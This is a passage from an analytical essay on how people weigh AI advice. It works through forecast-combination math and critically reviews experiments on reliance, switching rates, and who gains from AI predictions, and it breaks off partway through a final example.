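Forecasters have long used this result. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces it to Bates and Granger (1969). Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, applied it to the case of a judge and an advisor whose errors are unrelated.

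The curve is symmetric around the best weight, so twice that weight gives the same error as zero weight. Any weight between zero and twice the best weight makes the participant more accurate, and any larger weight makes them less accurate.

### A worked example

Shafti and colleagues do not report their participants' RMSE or how strongly participants' errors correlated with each AI's, so this example assumes an RMSE of 4.0 and a correlation of 0.5. A positive correlation is realistic because, according to *Combining Forecasts* (2020), forecasts are "almost always positively correlated and often highly so". The example also assumes that people actually give the AI a weight of 0.4, which is reasonable because Liu and Sinchaisri found average per-trial weights between 0.38 and 0.44.

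The last column of the table keeps the poor AI's RMSE at 4.1 but raises the correlation to 0.9.

| RMSE of | Good AI (2.9), r = 0.5 | Poor AI (4.1), r = 0.5 | Poor AI (4.1), r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| AI alone | 2.90 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Final response, weight 0.4 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 3.94 |
| Final response, best weight | 2.81 | 3.51 | 3.94 |
| Best weight | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

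Two groups can differ greatly in how much they rely on an AI and still have almost the same final error. With the good AI, participants give its predictions only half the weight they should, yet they get most of the available benefit. Error changes little near the best weight, so any weight from 0.6 to 1 would give an RMSE between 2.81 and 2.90. With the poor AI and a correlation of 0.5, participants who raised their weight from 0.3 to 0.65 would be exactly as accurate as before.

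The overlap also affects which AI is more useful. An AI with an RMSE of 3.5 is less accurate than the good AI, but if its errors were unrelated to the participant's, a weight of 0.4 would reduce the final RMSE to 2.78 instead of 3.14. Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, similarly conclude from a general model that training an AI to be as accurate as possible on its own is usually not the best policy when people combine its predictions with other information.

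If the participant's and the AI's errors are correlated strongly enough, the best weight can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that this happens once the correlation exceeds the smaller RMSE divided by the larger one, which for the good AI is 2.9/4.0, or about 0.73. Above that threshold, a participant should move past the AI's prediction, which few people would think of doing. If the two usually err in the same direction and the participant errs by more, the truth tends to lie on the far side of the AI's answer.

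### When a poor AI helps, does nothing or harms

If the participant's errors and the poor AI's errors have a correlation of 0.5, using the AI reduces the participant's RMSE from 4.00 to 3.52. This happens even though the AI is slightly less accurate than the participant, because some of their errors cancel.

With a correlation of 0.9, the same AI reduces the RMSE only to 3.94, because it mostly makes the same errors as the participants. They already give its predictions almost exactly the right weight, so better judgement about how much to rely on it would not help.

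A poor AI can also have no effect because of how people use it. The formula assumes that a participant moves the same fraction of the way on every trial. Suppose instead that they adopt the AI's answer on a random 40% of trials and keep their own on the rest. Their average weight is still 0.4, but they never average the two answers, so no errors cancel. Claeskens and colleagues show that weights that vary independently of the forecasts add

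variance of the weight × mean squared gap

to the mean squared error. With a correlation of 0.5, the final RMSE then rises from 3.14 to 3.60 with the good AI and from 3.52 to 4.04 with the poor one, which is slightly worse than ignoring it. This matters because people often do choose between the two answers. In four experiments that Bednarik and Schultze cite, judges chose one estimate outright in nearly half of cases and took the simple average in about a fifth.

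A poor AI does real harm at moderate weights only if it is much worse than the participant or shares most of their mistakes. With an AI RMSE of 6 and a correlation of 0.6, the best weight is only 0.07, and a weight of 0.4 raises the participant's RMSE from 4.00 to 4.29. The AI with an RMSE of 4.1 can also harm people who are good at the task. At a weight of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, it barely changes an RMSE of 3.0, which becomes 2.98, but raises an RMSE of 2.5 to 2.72. In the grade task, though, an RMSE of 2.5 would beat the best models that Cortez and Silva built without the earlier grades.

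*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason people might put too much weight on a weak AI. It defines the benefit of AI assistance as the most an ideal user could gain from the AI's information, minus a penalty for using that information badly. Its imperfect user knows how accurate their own predictions and the AI's are but treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, a mistake called correlation neglect. Such a user would give the AI with an RMSE of 6 a weight of 0.31 and end with an RMSE of 4.15.

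In their model, the overlap coefficient, r × a/h, is the share of the AI's information that the user already has. If the coefficient is below one half, even a weak AI helps this user. If it is above one half, a weak AI harms them until it becomes accurate enough for its new information to outweigh the double counting. As the AI keeps improving, it eventually does better alone than the user does with its help.

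Correlation neglect adds little error in the grade example because it would lead to a weight of 0.66 on the good AI, which is well within the flat part of the curve. Egocentric discounting, which lowers the weight people give the AI, is probably the bigger problem there. With a weak AI, discounting could even help by keeping people from giving it too much weight.

### Reading the 2022 result

In the grade experiment, errors fell significantly only with the good AI. Shafti and colleagues take this to suggest that the poor AI's recommendations did not help, but the poor AI could have helped without producing a significant result. If errors are normally distributed, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the RMSE. In the worked example, with a correlation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.4, participants' mean absolute error would then fall by about 0.7 grade points with the good AI and 0.4 with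 the poor one. An experiment could easily detect the larger improvement and miss the smaller one.

The result would fit equally well if the correlation were near 0.9, if participants mostly ignored the poor AI, or if they switched between the two answers instead of averaging them. The remedy depends on the explanation, since a developer could reduce the correlation by training the AI to predict what people miss, but an AI that people ignore may only need to be presented better.

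Shafti and colleagues could narrow the possibilities with the responses they already have. They could report the average improvement with each AI and its confidence interval, which would show how large a benefit the data can rule out. They could also calculate the correlation between participants' first errors and the AI's errors, and check how accurate participants would have been if they had always answered halfway between their first response and the AI's prediction. Participants missed an available benefit if these halfway answers would have been much more accurate than their final responses. If the halfway answers would have been no more accurate than the first responses, simple averaging would have helped little.

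### Human alone, AI alone and a fixed average

An experiment about final errors needs three baselines. The first is how well people do without the AI. Their initial answers provide this, although people may put less effort into an answer they know they can revise. A separate group that never sees the AI would show whether this happens.

Comparing participants' final error with the AI's own error on the test cases shows whether the human added anything. In the worked example, participants with the good AI reduce their error from 4.00 to 3.14, but the AI's own error is only 2.90. With the poor AI and a correlation of 0.5, participants end with a larger error of 3.52, but it is smaller than both their initial error and the AI's.

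The third baseline is a fixed average of the first response and the AI's prediction. It shows whether participants did better by judging when and how far to move than they would have by always averaging. If the correlation is 0.5, this baseline would have an RMSE of 3.00 with the good AI and 3.51 with the poor one. Participants should have a lower RMSE than the baseline if they can tell when the AI is likely to be right, and will often have a higher one if they can't.

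A simple average is hard to beat. Weights calculated from past errors to be the best possible often do worse than equal weights, a result forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. Claeskens and colleagues explain that the calculated weights are uncertain, which adds error. *Forecast combinations* likewise reports that methods that ignore correlations have done better than methods that estimate them.

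The same applies to someone who has just finished training. Calculating the best weight from 30 trials would add about one thirtieth to the lowest possible mean squared error. The RMSE would be about 2.85 with the good AI, still better than the fixed average, but 3.56 with the poor one, slightly worse than the average. Participants' own weights will be less precise than the calculated ones. Bednarik and Schultze similarly conclude that, for imperfect judges, weighting by perceived accuracy beats averaging when one source is clearly better, while averaging is safer when the two are similarly accurate or hard to tell apart.

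### Pooled results and missing feedback

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The team expressed each difference between these conditions as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

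| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people were more accurate with AI than without it, but less accurate than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. Part of this shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because the higher of two measured averages tends to be inflated by luck. That is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between the last two rows.

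In the worked example, a constant weight of 0.4 is enough to produce the same pattern. The final answer is more accurate than the better source when the AI is slightly worse than the person, and less accurate when the AI is clearly better. But about 85% of the pooled results come from tasks where people chose among fixed options and so couldn't average two answers. Someone who switches at random in such a task will end up with accuracy between their own and the AI's. To beat both, they have to switch in cases where the AI is more likely than they are to be right.

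Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising those cases. They cite experiments that used the same design for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds, with an AI that was 73% accurate at both. In spotting fake reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. In classifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

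Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They recoded all 74 papers in the analysis and found that a typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, people working with the AI tended to beat the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.30, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31, from −0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

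The argument is plausible, and it fits the experiments in which Jones and colleagues found that people needed feedback to learn from an adviser's record. But the favourable estimate comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that made the AI's weaknesses easier to see. Berger and colleagues checked the study characteristics recorded in the original analysis and found the same direction of effect each time, but they call their evidence tentative.

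Learning how much to rely on an AI in general also has a limited benefit. With the good AI, learning the best weight would reduce people's RMSE from 3.14 to 2.81, only 0.09 below that of the AI alone. To gain more, they would need feedback that teaches them which predictions to follow. A training-then-testing experiment could measure this by giving feedback during training to a random half of participants and comparing everyone's final errors with all three baselines.

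The 2024 analysis mostly covers older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for, read and pool experiments with generative AI, and found much the same averages in an almost entirely new set of studies. As of October 2026, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, so most of these experiments could not show whether the human added anything to what the AI could do alone. The new analysis also excludes simple predictive models like those in the grade task.

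### Combining answers without giving advice

If people use advice poorly, one alternative is not to show it to them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

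The researchers simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When a person disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time, whereas the independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. The second person was also more likely than the first to side with the AI when it was wrong, but the AI was right in 77% of cases.

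Five of the datasets contained each person's answers with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could divide people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. For each third, the table shows how many percentage points more accurate the tree was than AI advice, depending on who broke the ties.

| First person's unaided accuracy | Any second person | Low-accuracy second person | Middle | High-accuracy second person |
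|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +8.0 | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle | +3.2 | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High | +1.9 | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

The least accurate people appear to gain the most, and much of that gain comes from sending disagreements to a second person, who is usually a better judge than they are. When the second person was no better, AI advice worked slightly better than the tree. The table therefore doesn't show that less accurate people make the worst use of AI advice.

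The tree also uses more human labour, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. A fairer comparison would give the advice group the same extra help, for example by letting a second advised person settle disagreements. In practice, a second person would know that the first person and the AI had disagreed, which might change their judgement.

The tree also works poorly when the humans are close to guessing. If everyone's mistakes are unrelated, the tree would be right 86% of the time with people who are right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time. In one of the hotel-review datasets, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. By the same calculation, the tree would be right about 70% of the time there, much less often than the AI alone.

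For numerical predictions, a computer can do the independent aggregation by averaging the participant's first response with the AI's prediction. Someone other than the participant could also combine them. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment in which people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they had the same feedback about past accuracy. The two usual explanations are that people know the reasons only for their own answer and that they think too highly of themselves, but neither adequately accounted for the difference.

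How much a participant would gain from automatic averaging depends on how they already use the AI. With the good AI in the worked example, averaging gives an RMSE of 3.00. Someone who always moves 40% of the way toward the AI's answer has an RMSE of 3.14, so averaging would help them only slightly. It would help someone much more if they moved 20% of the way (3.53) or adopted the AI's answer on a random 40% of trials (3.60).

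## Responses when the AI is right and when it is wrong

An automatic average gives all of the AI's predictions the same weight. To do better, people have to follow its good predictions more closely than its bad ones.

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. An AI gets 90 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First response right | 63 | 7 |
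| First response wrong | 27 | 3 |

If the person always adopts the AI's answer, they correct 27 mistakes but give up 7 right answers, so their score rises from 70 to 90. Their ten remaining mistakes are the same ones the AI makes. Someone who always knew which of two conflicting answers to choose would score 97.

A training phase can teach people that the AI is right 90% of the time, but it can teach them to recognise the AI's errors only if those errors have something in common or look wrong to someone who knows the subject. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) likewise distinguishes systematic errors, which people can identify, from random ones, which they can't.

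### Switching when wrong and keeping when right

Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates, both based on cases where the person and the AI disagree:

- The correct-switch rate is how often people adopt the AI's answer when their first response was wrong and the AI is right.
- The correct-keep rate is how often people keep their first response when it was right and the AI is wrong.

Someone who always follows the AI has a correct-switch rate of 100% and a correct-keep rate of 0%. Someone who switches on a random 60% of disagreements has rates of 60% and 40%. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, because they switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. A total above 100% means that people switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

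Even good discrimination may add little when the AI is very accurate. With both rates at 80%, the person in the example would correct 21.6 mistakes and give up 1.4 right answers, for a score of 90.2, which is hardly better than always following the AI. To beat the AI, a person has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. In this example, the AI offers 27 useful corrections and only 7 harmful ones, so even someone who never gave up a right answer would have to accept more than 74% of the useful corrections to beat it.

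Schemmer and colleagues measured both rates with 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers picked reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Without explanations, the correct-switch rate was 29.6% and the correct-keep rate was 71.9%. People mostly kept their first response, and they switched to wrong answers (28.1%) almost as often as to right ones. This weakens Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the correct-keep rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

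Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the correct-switch rate to 38.9% (p = 0.05) and left the correct-keep rate at 69.5%. People had little basis for judging the advice, since they could identify only about 55% of the reviews correctly on their own.

### Better and worse numerical predictions

When participants predict grades, an experimenter can class each of the AI's predictions as better or worse than the participant's first response, depending on which is closer to the true grade, and then calculate the average weight on the AI for each class. A participant who predicts 8, sees the AI's 14 and settles on 11 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. The AI's prediction is better if the true grade is 13 and worse if it is 7. A participant who moves halfway in both situations is not discriminating between good and bad predictions.

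These classes are crude, because moving towards a worse prediction can still help. If the true grade is 10, a first response of 8 misses by 2 and an AI prediction of 13 misses by 3, but the point halfway between them misses by only 0.5. A finer measure starts from the weight that would have been best on each case:

best weight = (true grade − first response) / (AI's prediction − first response),

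with negative values counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. The three examples give best weights of 0.83, 0 and 0.4. The experimenter can then check whether participants gave the AI more weight on the cases where it deserved more. As in other comparisons of weights, the analysis should also include the gap.

Shafti and colleagues could apply this to their 2022 data, because the larger shifts they found after larger first errors may only reflect larger gaps. By the earlier calculation, about 12 of the good AI's 30 predictions would be worse than a typical participant's, which is enough to compare the two classes across the whole group.

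### Planted mistakes after training

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier series of experiments in which 3,800 people predicted apartment prices with the help of a simple model. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten New York apartments and saw the actual price after each. They then priced ten more ordinary apartments and two strange ones, such as a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced both strange apartments because it added $350,000 for every bathroom.

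On the ordinary apartments, people without the model missed by about $331,000 on average, while people with it missed by $232,000 to $248,000, depending on how the researchers presented it. On the strange apartment that had a known sale price, people with the model corrected some of its mistake but still made larger errors than people who had never seen its prediction.

The strange apartments always came last, so that the model's mistakes on them could not lower people's trust in its predictions for the ordinary ones. People therefore saw those mistakes after 20 ordinary predictions, when they had little reason to expect them. They might have been more careful if they had seen the model fail earlier.

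Seeing the model's formula made people follow its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment more closely, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected it to help people catch the mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout, so in a later experiment with 800 people, they showed some participants a message saying the apartment was unusual. These participants followed the inflated prices less closely, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference.

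### Advice that got worse partway

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, changed the AI's accuracy during the test. Their 131 participants classified 216 images, either sorting geometric shapes into two types or judging whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They classified all the images without help in one session, then again in a second session with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice had a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three.

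Participants accepted 85.5% of the correct advice and 45.2% of the wrong advice. These figures include advice that matched the answer a participant had already given alone, so someone who ignored the AI and repeated their earlier answers would have been counted as accepting about 66% of the correct advice and 33% of the wrong advice.

The switching rates avoid this problem, but the paper's main table of them has its "yes" and "no" column labels swapped. As printed, the table shows people switching to wrong advice 65.5% of the time and to correct advice only 25.8% of the time. The text describes the opposite pattern, and a later table that splits the same counts between two groups of participants has the correct labels.

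The printed version is also arithmetically impossible. Participants gave the AI's answer on 19,288 of the trials with correct advice. If only 1,958 of those were switches, participants must have already agreed with the AI on the other 17,330, but there were only 14,969 such trials. The correct-switch rate was therefore 74.2%, and the correct-keep rate was 65.4%.

Even the corrected rates don't isolate the AI's influence, because at least a day usually passed between the sessions and people sometimes change their minds without advice. The counts also include the trials where the AI agreed with the earlier answer. The table shows how often participants were right in the second session.

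| Earlier answer, without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 91% | 65% |
| Wrong | 74% | 33% |

Participants corrected a third of their earlier mistakes even when the AI repeated them, so they would probably have made some of the switches to correct advice anyway. Peters and Scharlau chose at random which advice would be wrong, so the images were about equally hard in both columns. The differences within each row therefore show the AI's influence. On images that participants had got wrong alone, accuracy was 41 percentage points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice. On images they had got right, it was 26 points higher. The advice influenced participants more on the images they had got wrong, perhaps because they were less sure of those answers.

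Participants' ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice was still not enough to beat the AI. They rejected 3,147 pieces of wrong advice but also 3,266 pieces of correct advice. Their accuracy rose from 66.5% alone to 79.3% with advice, slightly below the 79.7% they would have reached by following all of it.

Peters and Scharlau told about half of the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These participants accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0% in the other group, and gained slightly less from correct advice. The message about strange apartments probably worked better because it identified which cases to examine, while a general warning only indicates that some of the advice is bad.

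Performance fell during the blocks with poor advice and then returned to its earlier level, so the poor advice seems to have had little lasting effect on how people used the AI. The effect on trust is less clear, because Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that trust rose after the advice got worse, but in their discussion that it fell. Participants who reported more trust gained more from correct advice (correlation 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). Trust seems to have made people follow the AI more without helping them choose when to do so.

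### Faces that the AI gets wrong

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested people on face matching, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Participants received predictions from a real face-recognition model that was right on about 93% of pairs. In the first experiment, with 94 participants, accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower when the model was wrong than when it was right. Accuracy when the model was wrong was also lower than participants' overall accuracy without the AI.

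Kokje and colleagues attribute the drop to people relying too much on the AI, but the pairs that the model got wrong may also have been harder for people. Another paper from the same group, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), supports the second explanation. In one of its experiments, 86 people answered before seeing any prediction. They were right on 89% of the pairs that the model got right and 74% of those it got wrong, a difference of 15 points. The two experiments used different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that difficulty explains much of the 19-point drop.

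Kokje and colleagues found that telling participants the model was 95% or 70% accurate made no clear difference to how well they did when it was wrong. This is not surprising, since an overall figure does not show which predictions are wrong. In another experiment, 75 participants also saw how similar the model had rated the two faces. These scores helped participants only when the model was right, although they could also have helped them spot its mistakes, most of which had scores close to the cut-off between "same" and "different".

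Good experiences with an AI can make its later mistakes more damaging. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants received feedback while the AI was always right. They came to rely on it more and then made more errors when it was wrong, much like the people in Jones and colleagues' experiments whose chat assistant had always been right. Learning that the AI was good did not help them recognise its mistakes.

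### Answering before or after seeing the AI

Many researchers have hoped that people who answer before seeing the AI's prediction will be less easily misled, because they have to think about the case themselves and can compare their own answer with the AI's. The risk is that they will stick to their answer when the AI is right.

The experiment with 86 people tested this directly. Each participant judged 40 pairs without the AI, 40 with its prediction on the screen from the start, and 40 by answering first. In the last set, they saw the prediction only if it contradicted their answer, and could then change it. In those disagreements, they kept a right answer against wrong advice 83.9% of the time. They kept a wrong answer against right advice 40.8% of the time, so they switched to the right answer in the other 59.2% of cases. The rates of keeping a right answer and switching from a wrong one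 add up to 143%, so these participants distinguished right advice from wrong much better than the people judging hotel reviews.

The table shows the errors per 100 pairs in the two conditions with the AI.

| Type of error | Prediction shown at once | Answering first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, participant wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| AI wrong, participant gave the same answer | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| All errors | 7.7 | 6.8 |

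Answering first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. Of the 2.8 errors they shared with the AI, they had made 1.9 on their own, and because the AI had made the same mistake, nothing prompted them to look again. Kokje and colleagues report that answering first works better when the AI is wrong if these trials are left out. But that comparison is unfair, because it removes pairs that participants found difficult from only one of the two conditions.

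On the pairs the AI got wrong, participants' first responses were right 74% of the time, but seeing a message that contradicted them reduced this to 62%. People who saw the wrong prediction from the start were right about 72% of the time. The difference between the conditions was significant, though each had only 258 of these trials. The message appeared only when participants disagreed with the AI, so they may have taken it as a hint that they were wrong.

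When people answered before seeing the AI's prediction, their overall accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5% but not significantly better than when they saw the prediction immediately. With an AI this accurate, people made more errors by rejecting correct advice (4.0 per 100 pairs) than by giving up their own correct answers (0.9 per 100).

An experiment from the same paper fits the expected trade-off better. Its 80 participants could look at the face pair before deciding whether to see the AI's prediction, and they asked for it on about a quarter of trials. Compared with seeing every prediction immediately, they did slightly worse when the AI was right and somewhat better when it was wrong, although the improvement was not significant. Their overall accuracy was about the same.

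*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found that answering before seeing the AI's prediction made people more likely to accept wrong advice. In a task similar to the grade experiment, about 300 people predicted whether students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right on 11 of 15 students. Half saw its predictions immediately and half answered first. Those who answered first switched to the AI's answer in 34.7% of the cases where they disagreed with it, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, the same as the AI's.

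The increase in accepted wrong advice was highly significant (p = 0.001), but it comes from only four students whose outcomes the AI got wrong. The analysis accounted for some students being harder to predict than others, but it treated the effect of answering first as the same for every student, so the result might have differed with four other students. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's advice. Participants had no financial incentive to be accurate, so the result may not hold where mistakes have serious consequences.

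Earlier studies were more favourable to answering first. Spillner and colleagues describe one in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. But agreeing less helps only if people reject more wrong predictions than right ones. Spillner and colleagues also describe an experiment in which answering first reduced the acceptance of wrong advice, compared with showing people the AI's prediction and an explanation at once. That comparison changed both the order and the explanation, so the explanation may have contributed to the difference.

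Answering first is therefore not a dependable safeguard, and it takes longer. Spillner and colleagues' participants took 16.4 minutes on average when they answered first and 13.8 when they did not. Answering first more clearly benefits researchers, who need a first response to calculate the correct-switch and correct-keep rates directly.

Researchers can also collect first responses in a separate session, as Peters and Scharlau did. People are then less likely to stick to an answer they have just given, but changes of mind unrelated to the AI add noise. As a third option, Schemmer and colleagues suggest using answers from people without AI to predict what each participant would have answered alone. Researchers could then study people who see the AI's prediction immediately, as most users do, but the rates would be only as accurate as the predicted answers.

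## Whether weaker performers are swayed more

Weaker performers have more to gain from a good AI, so they have good reason to follow it more closely. Shafti and colleagues conclude that they do, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They found that participants shifted further when their first response had a larger error, with a correlation of 0.31. Such a correlation could appear even if weak and strong performers treated the AI in exactly the same way.

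Suppose the AI's predictions are always perfect and everyone closes 40% of the gap between their first prediction and the AI's. Each person's gap then equals their first error, so someone who misses by 2 points shifts by 0.8, and someone who misses by 6 shifts by 2.4. The second person moves three times as far, although both give the AI the same weight. The correlation between first errors and shifts would be 1.

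### The correlation that equal weights produce

When the AI makes errors too, the gap no longer equals the participant's error, so the correlation is lower. How much lower depends on the participant's RMSE (h), the AI's RMSE (a) and the correlation between their errors (r). If the errors keep their signs, the correlation between the first error and the gap is

ρ = (ra − h) / √(h² + a² − 2rha).

This is usually negative, because someone who guesses too low normally has to move up to reach the AI's prediction. Shafti and colleagues ignored the signs and correlated the sizes of the errors with the sizes of the shifts. If the errors are normally distributed around zero and everyone closes the same fraction of every gap, that correlation is

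2 × (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ × arcsin ρ − 1) / (π − 2),

with the arcsine in radians. It follows from a formula for the covariance of two absolute values, which *Discrete total variation under the multinomial, Part 2* (2026) credits to Nabeya (1951). The weight doesn't appear in it, because multiplying every gap by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged.

With the values from the earlier worked example (a participant RMSE of 4.0 and an error correlation of 0.5), ρ is −0.71 for the good AI and −0.48 for the poor one. The expected correlations between error and shift are 0.47 and 0.21. Pooling equal numbers of trials from the two AIs gives 0.33, close to the 0.31 that Shafti and colleagues found.

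The close match is partly luck, since the participants' RMSE and the error correlation are both assumed. The table gives the expected correlation under other assumptions, with the participant RMSE held at 4.0.

| How participants use the AI | Error correlation | Good AI | Poor AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close 40% of every gap | 0 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Close 40% of every gap | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Close 40% of every gap | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
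| Adopt the AI's answer on a random 40% of trials | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

In the last row, both figures are below 0.31. If participants mostly chose between the two answers, the observed correlation might therefore be higher than chance switching would produce, which would mean that people did move more readily when they were wrong. Grades also have a minimum and a maximum, so the errors can't be exactly normal. The calculation shows only that a correlation of 0.31 is compatible both with weaker performers trusting the AI more than others did and with their trusting it no more.

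Shafti and colleagues could find the expected correlation without these assumptions. They could shuffle the observed weights across the trials with each AI, calculate the resulting shifts, and correlate those shifts with the first errors. Repeating this many times would show what correlation to expect when the weight is unrelated to the error.

### Bad answers and bad predictors

A large error on one trial is also weak evidence that someone predicts badly. Someone who predicts well will still miss by 8 points when a student with a promising record fails. Suppose participants' RMSEs average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Differences between people would account for only about 3% of the variation in the size of single-trial errors, and the rest would come from the students and from luck.

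Shafti and colleagues do not say whether each point in their graph is a trial or a person's average. They added random jitter to make the points easier to see, which suggests single trials, because individual grades often coincide and averages rarely do. The p-value is consistent with either, since a correlation of 0.31 would give p < 0.001 with 167 people or with about 5,000 trials. If the points are trials, the correlation mostly describes how each person's behavior varied from student to student.

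Averaging each person's shifts would allow comparisons between people, but those averages would still depend on the gap between each person's predictions and the AI's. With the good AI and an error correlation of 0.5, someone who always closes 40% of the gap shifts by 0.9 points on average if their RMSE is 3, and by 1.4 points if it is 5.

In their discussion, Shafti and colleagues write that the AI's quality had more impact on people who performed worse. If this interaction exists, the difference in reliance between the good and the poor AI should be larger among weak performers than among strong ones. A single correlation between error and shift can't test this. The test would require comparing at least four groups, weak and strong performers with each AI.

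### Measuring ability on other cases

Measuring skill and response on the same cases can be misleading, as a study of radiologists shows. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists who judged how likely 15 findings were on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. The researchers measured error in percentage points of probability, and the AI's benefit as the reduction in error.

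When Yu and colleagues measured unaided error and the AI's benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error was associated with 0.36 points more benefit (p < 0.001). When they used separate cases for the two, the association was no longer significant. Regression to the mean explains the difference. A radiologist who happens to read an X-ray badly will probably read it better the next time, with or without an AI, and the improvement looks like a benefit of the AI.

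In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026), 38 children told stories with and without an AI system. Those whose unaided stories scored lower improved more, with a correlation of −0.73 between unaided score and improvement. But improvement is the aided score minus the unaided score, so the correlation would be about −0.71 even if the two scores were unrelated and equally variable. The AI may have evened out the children's stories, or the scores may have been noisy. The researchers ran several checks but still warn that they can't rule out this problem without a separate test beforehand.

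In the grade experiment, the error and the gap both depend on the first response. The experimenter can avoid this overlap by measuring ability as each participant's typical error in the training phase, when they predicted 30 grades without help, because that measure doesn't use any of the answers they later revised. If participants saw different students, the experimenter should compare each error with other people's errors on the same student.

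The outcome should be the weight on the AI, not the shift. The mixed-effects model described earlier needs only one more term in its formula for the weight, b × participant's training error. If b is positive, weaker performers give the AI more weight. To test the claim about AI quality, the experimenter would add a second term that lets b differ between the two AIs.

With the good AI and an error correlation of 0.5, the best weight to give the AI is 0.53 for someone with an RMSE of 3 and 0.94 for someone with an RMSE of 5, so b would ideally be about 0.2 for each grade point of error. A value of zero would therefore not mean that people were using the AI well. If everyone gave the AI a weight of 0.4, for example, b would be zero, but the weaker performers would miss out on the most help.

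Thirty trials give only a rough measure of ability. With 30 trials, an RMSE of 4 has a standard error of about 0.5, which is as large as the assumed differences between people, so the estimate of b would be about half the true value. The experimenter could improve the estimate by adding the first responses from the test, always leaving out the student whose trial is being explained. With 59 trials per person, the estimate would be about two thirds of the true value.

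### Gaining more without being swayed more

Most recent researchers have asked who gains accuracy from an AI, rather than the separate question of who moves towards its answers. Suppose two people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and each person switches to the AI's answer on a random half of the questions where they disagree with it.

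| | Right 60% of the time alone | Right 75% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 44 | 35 |
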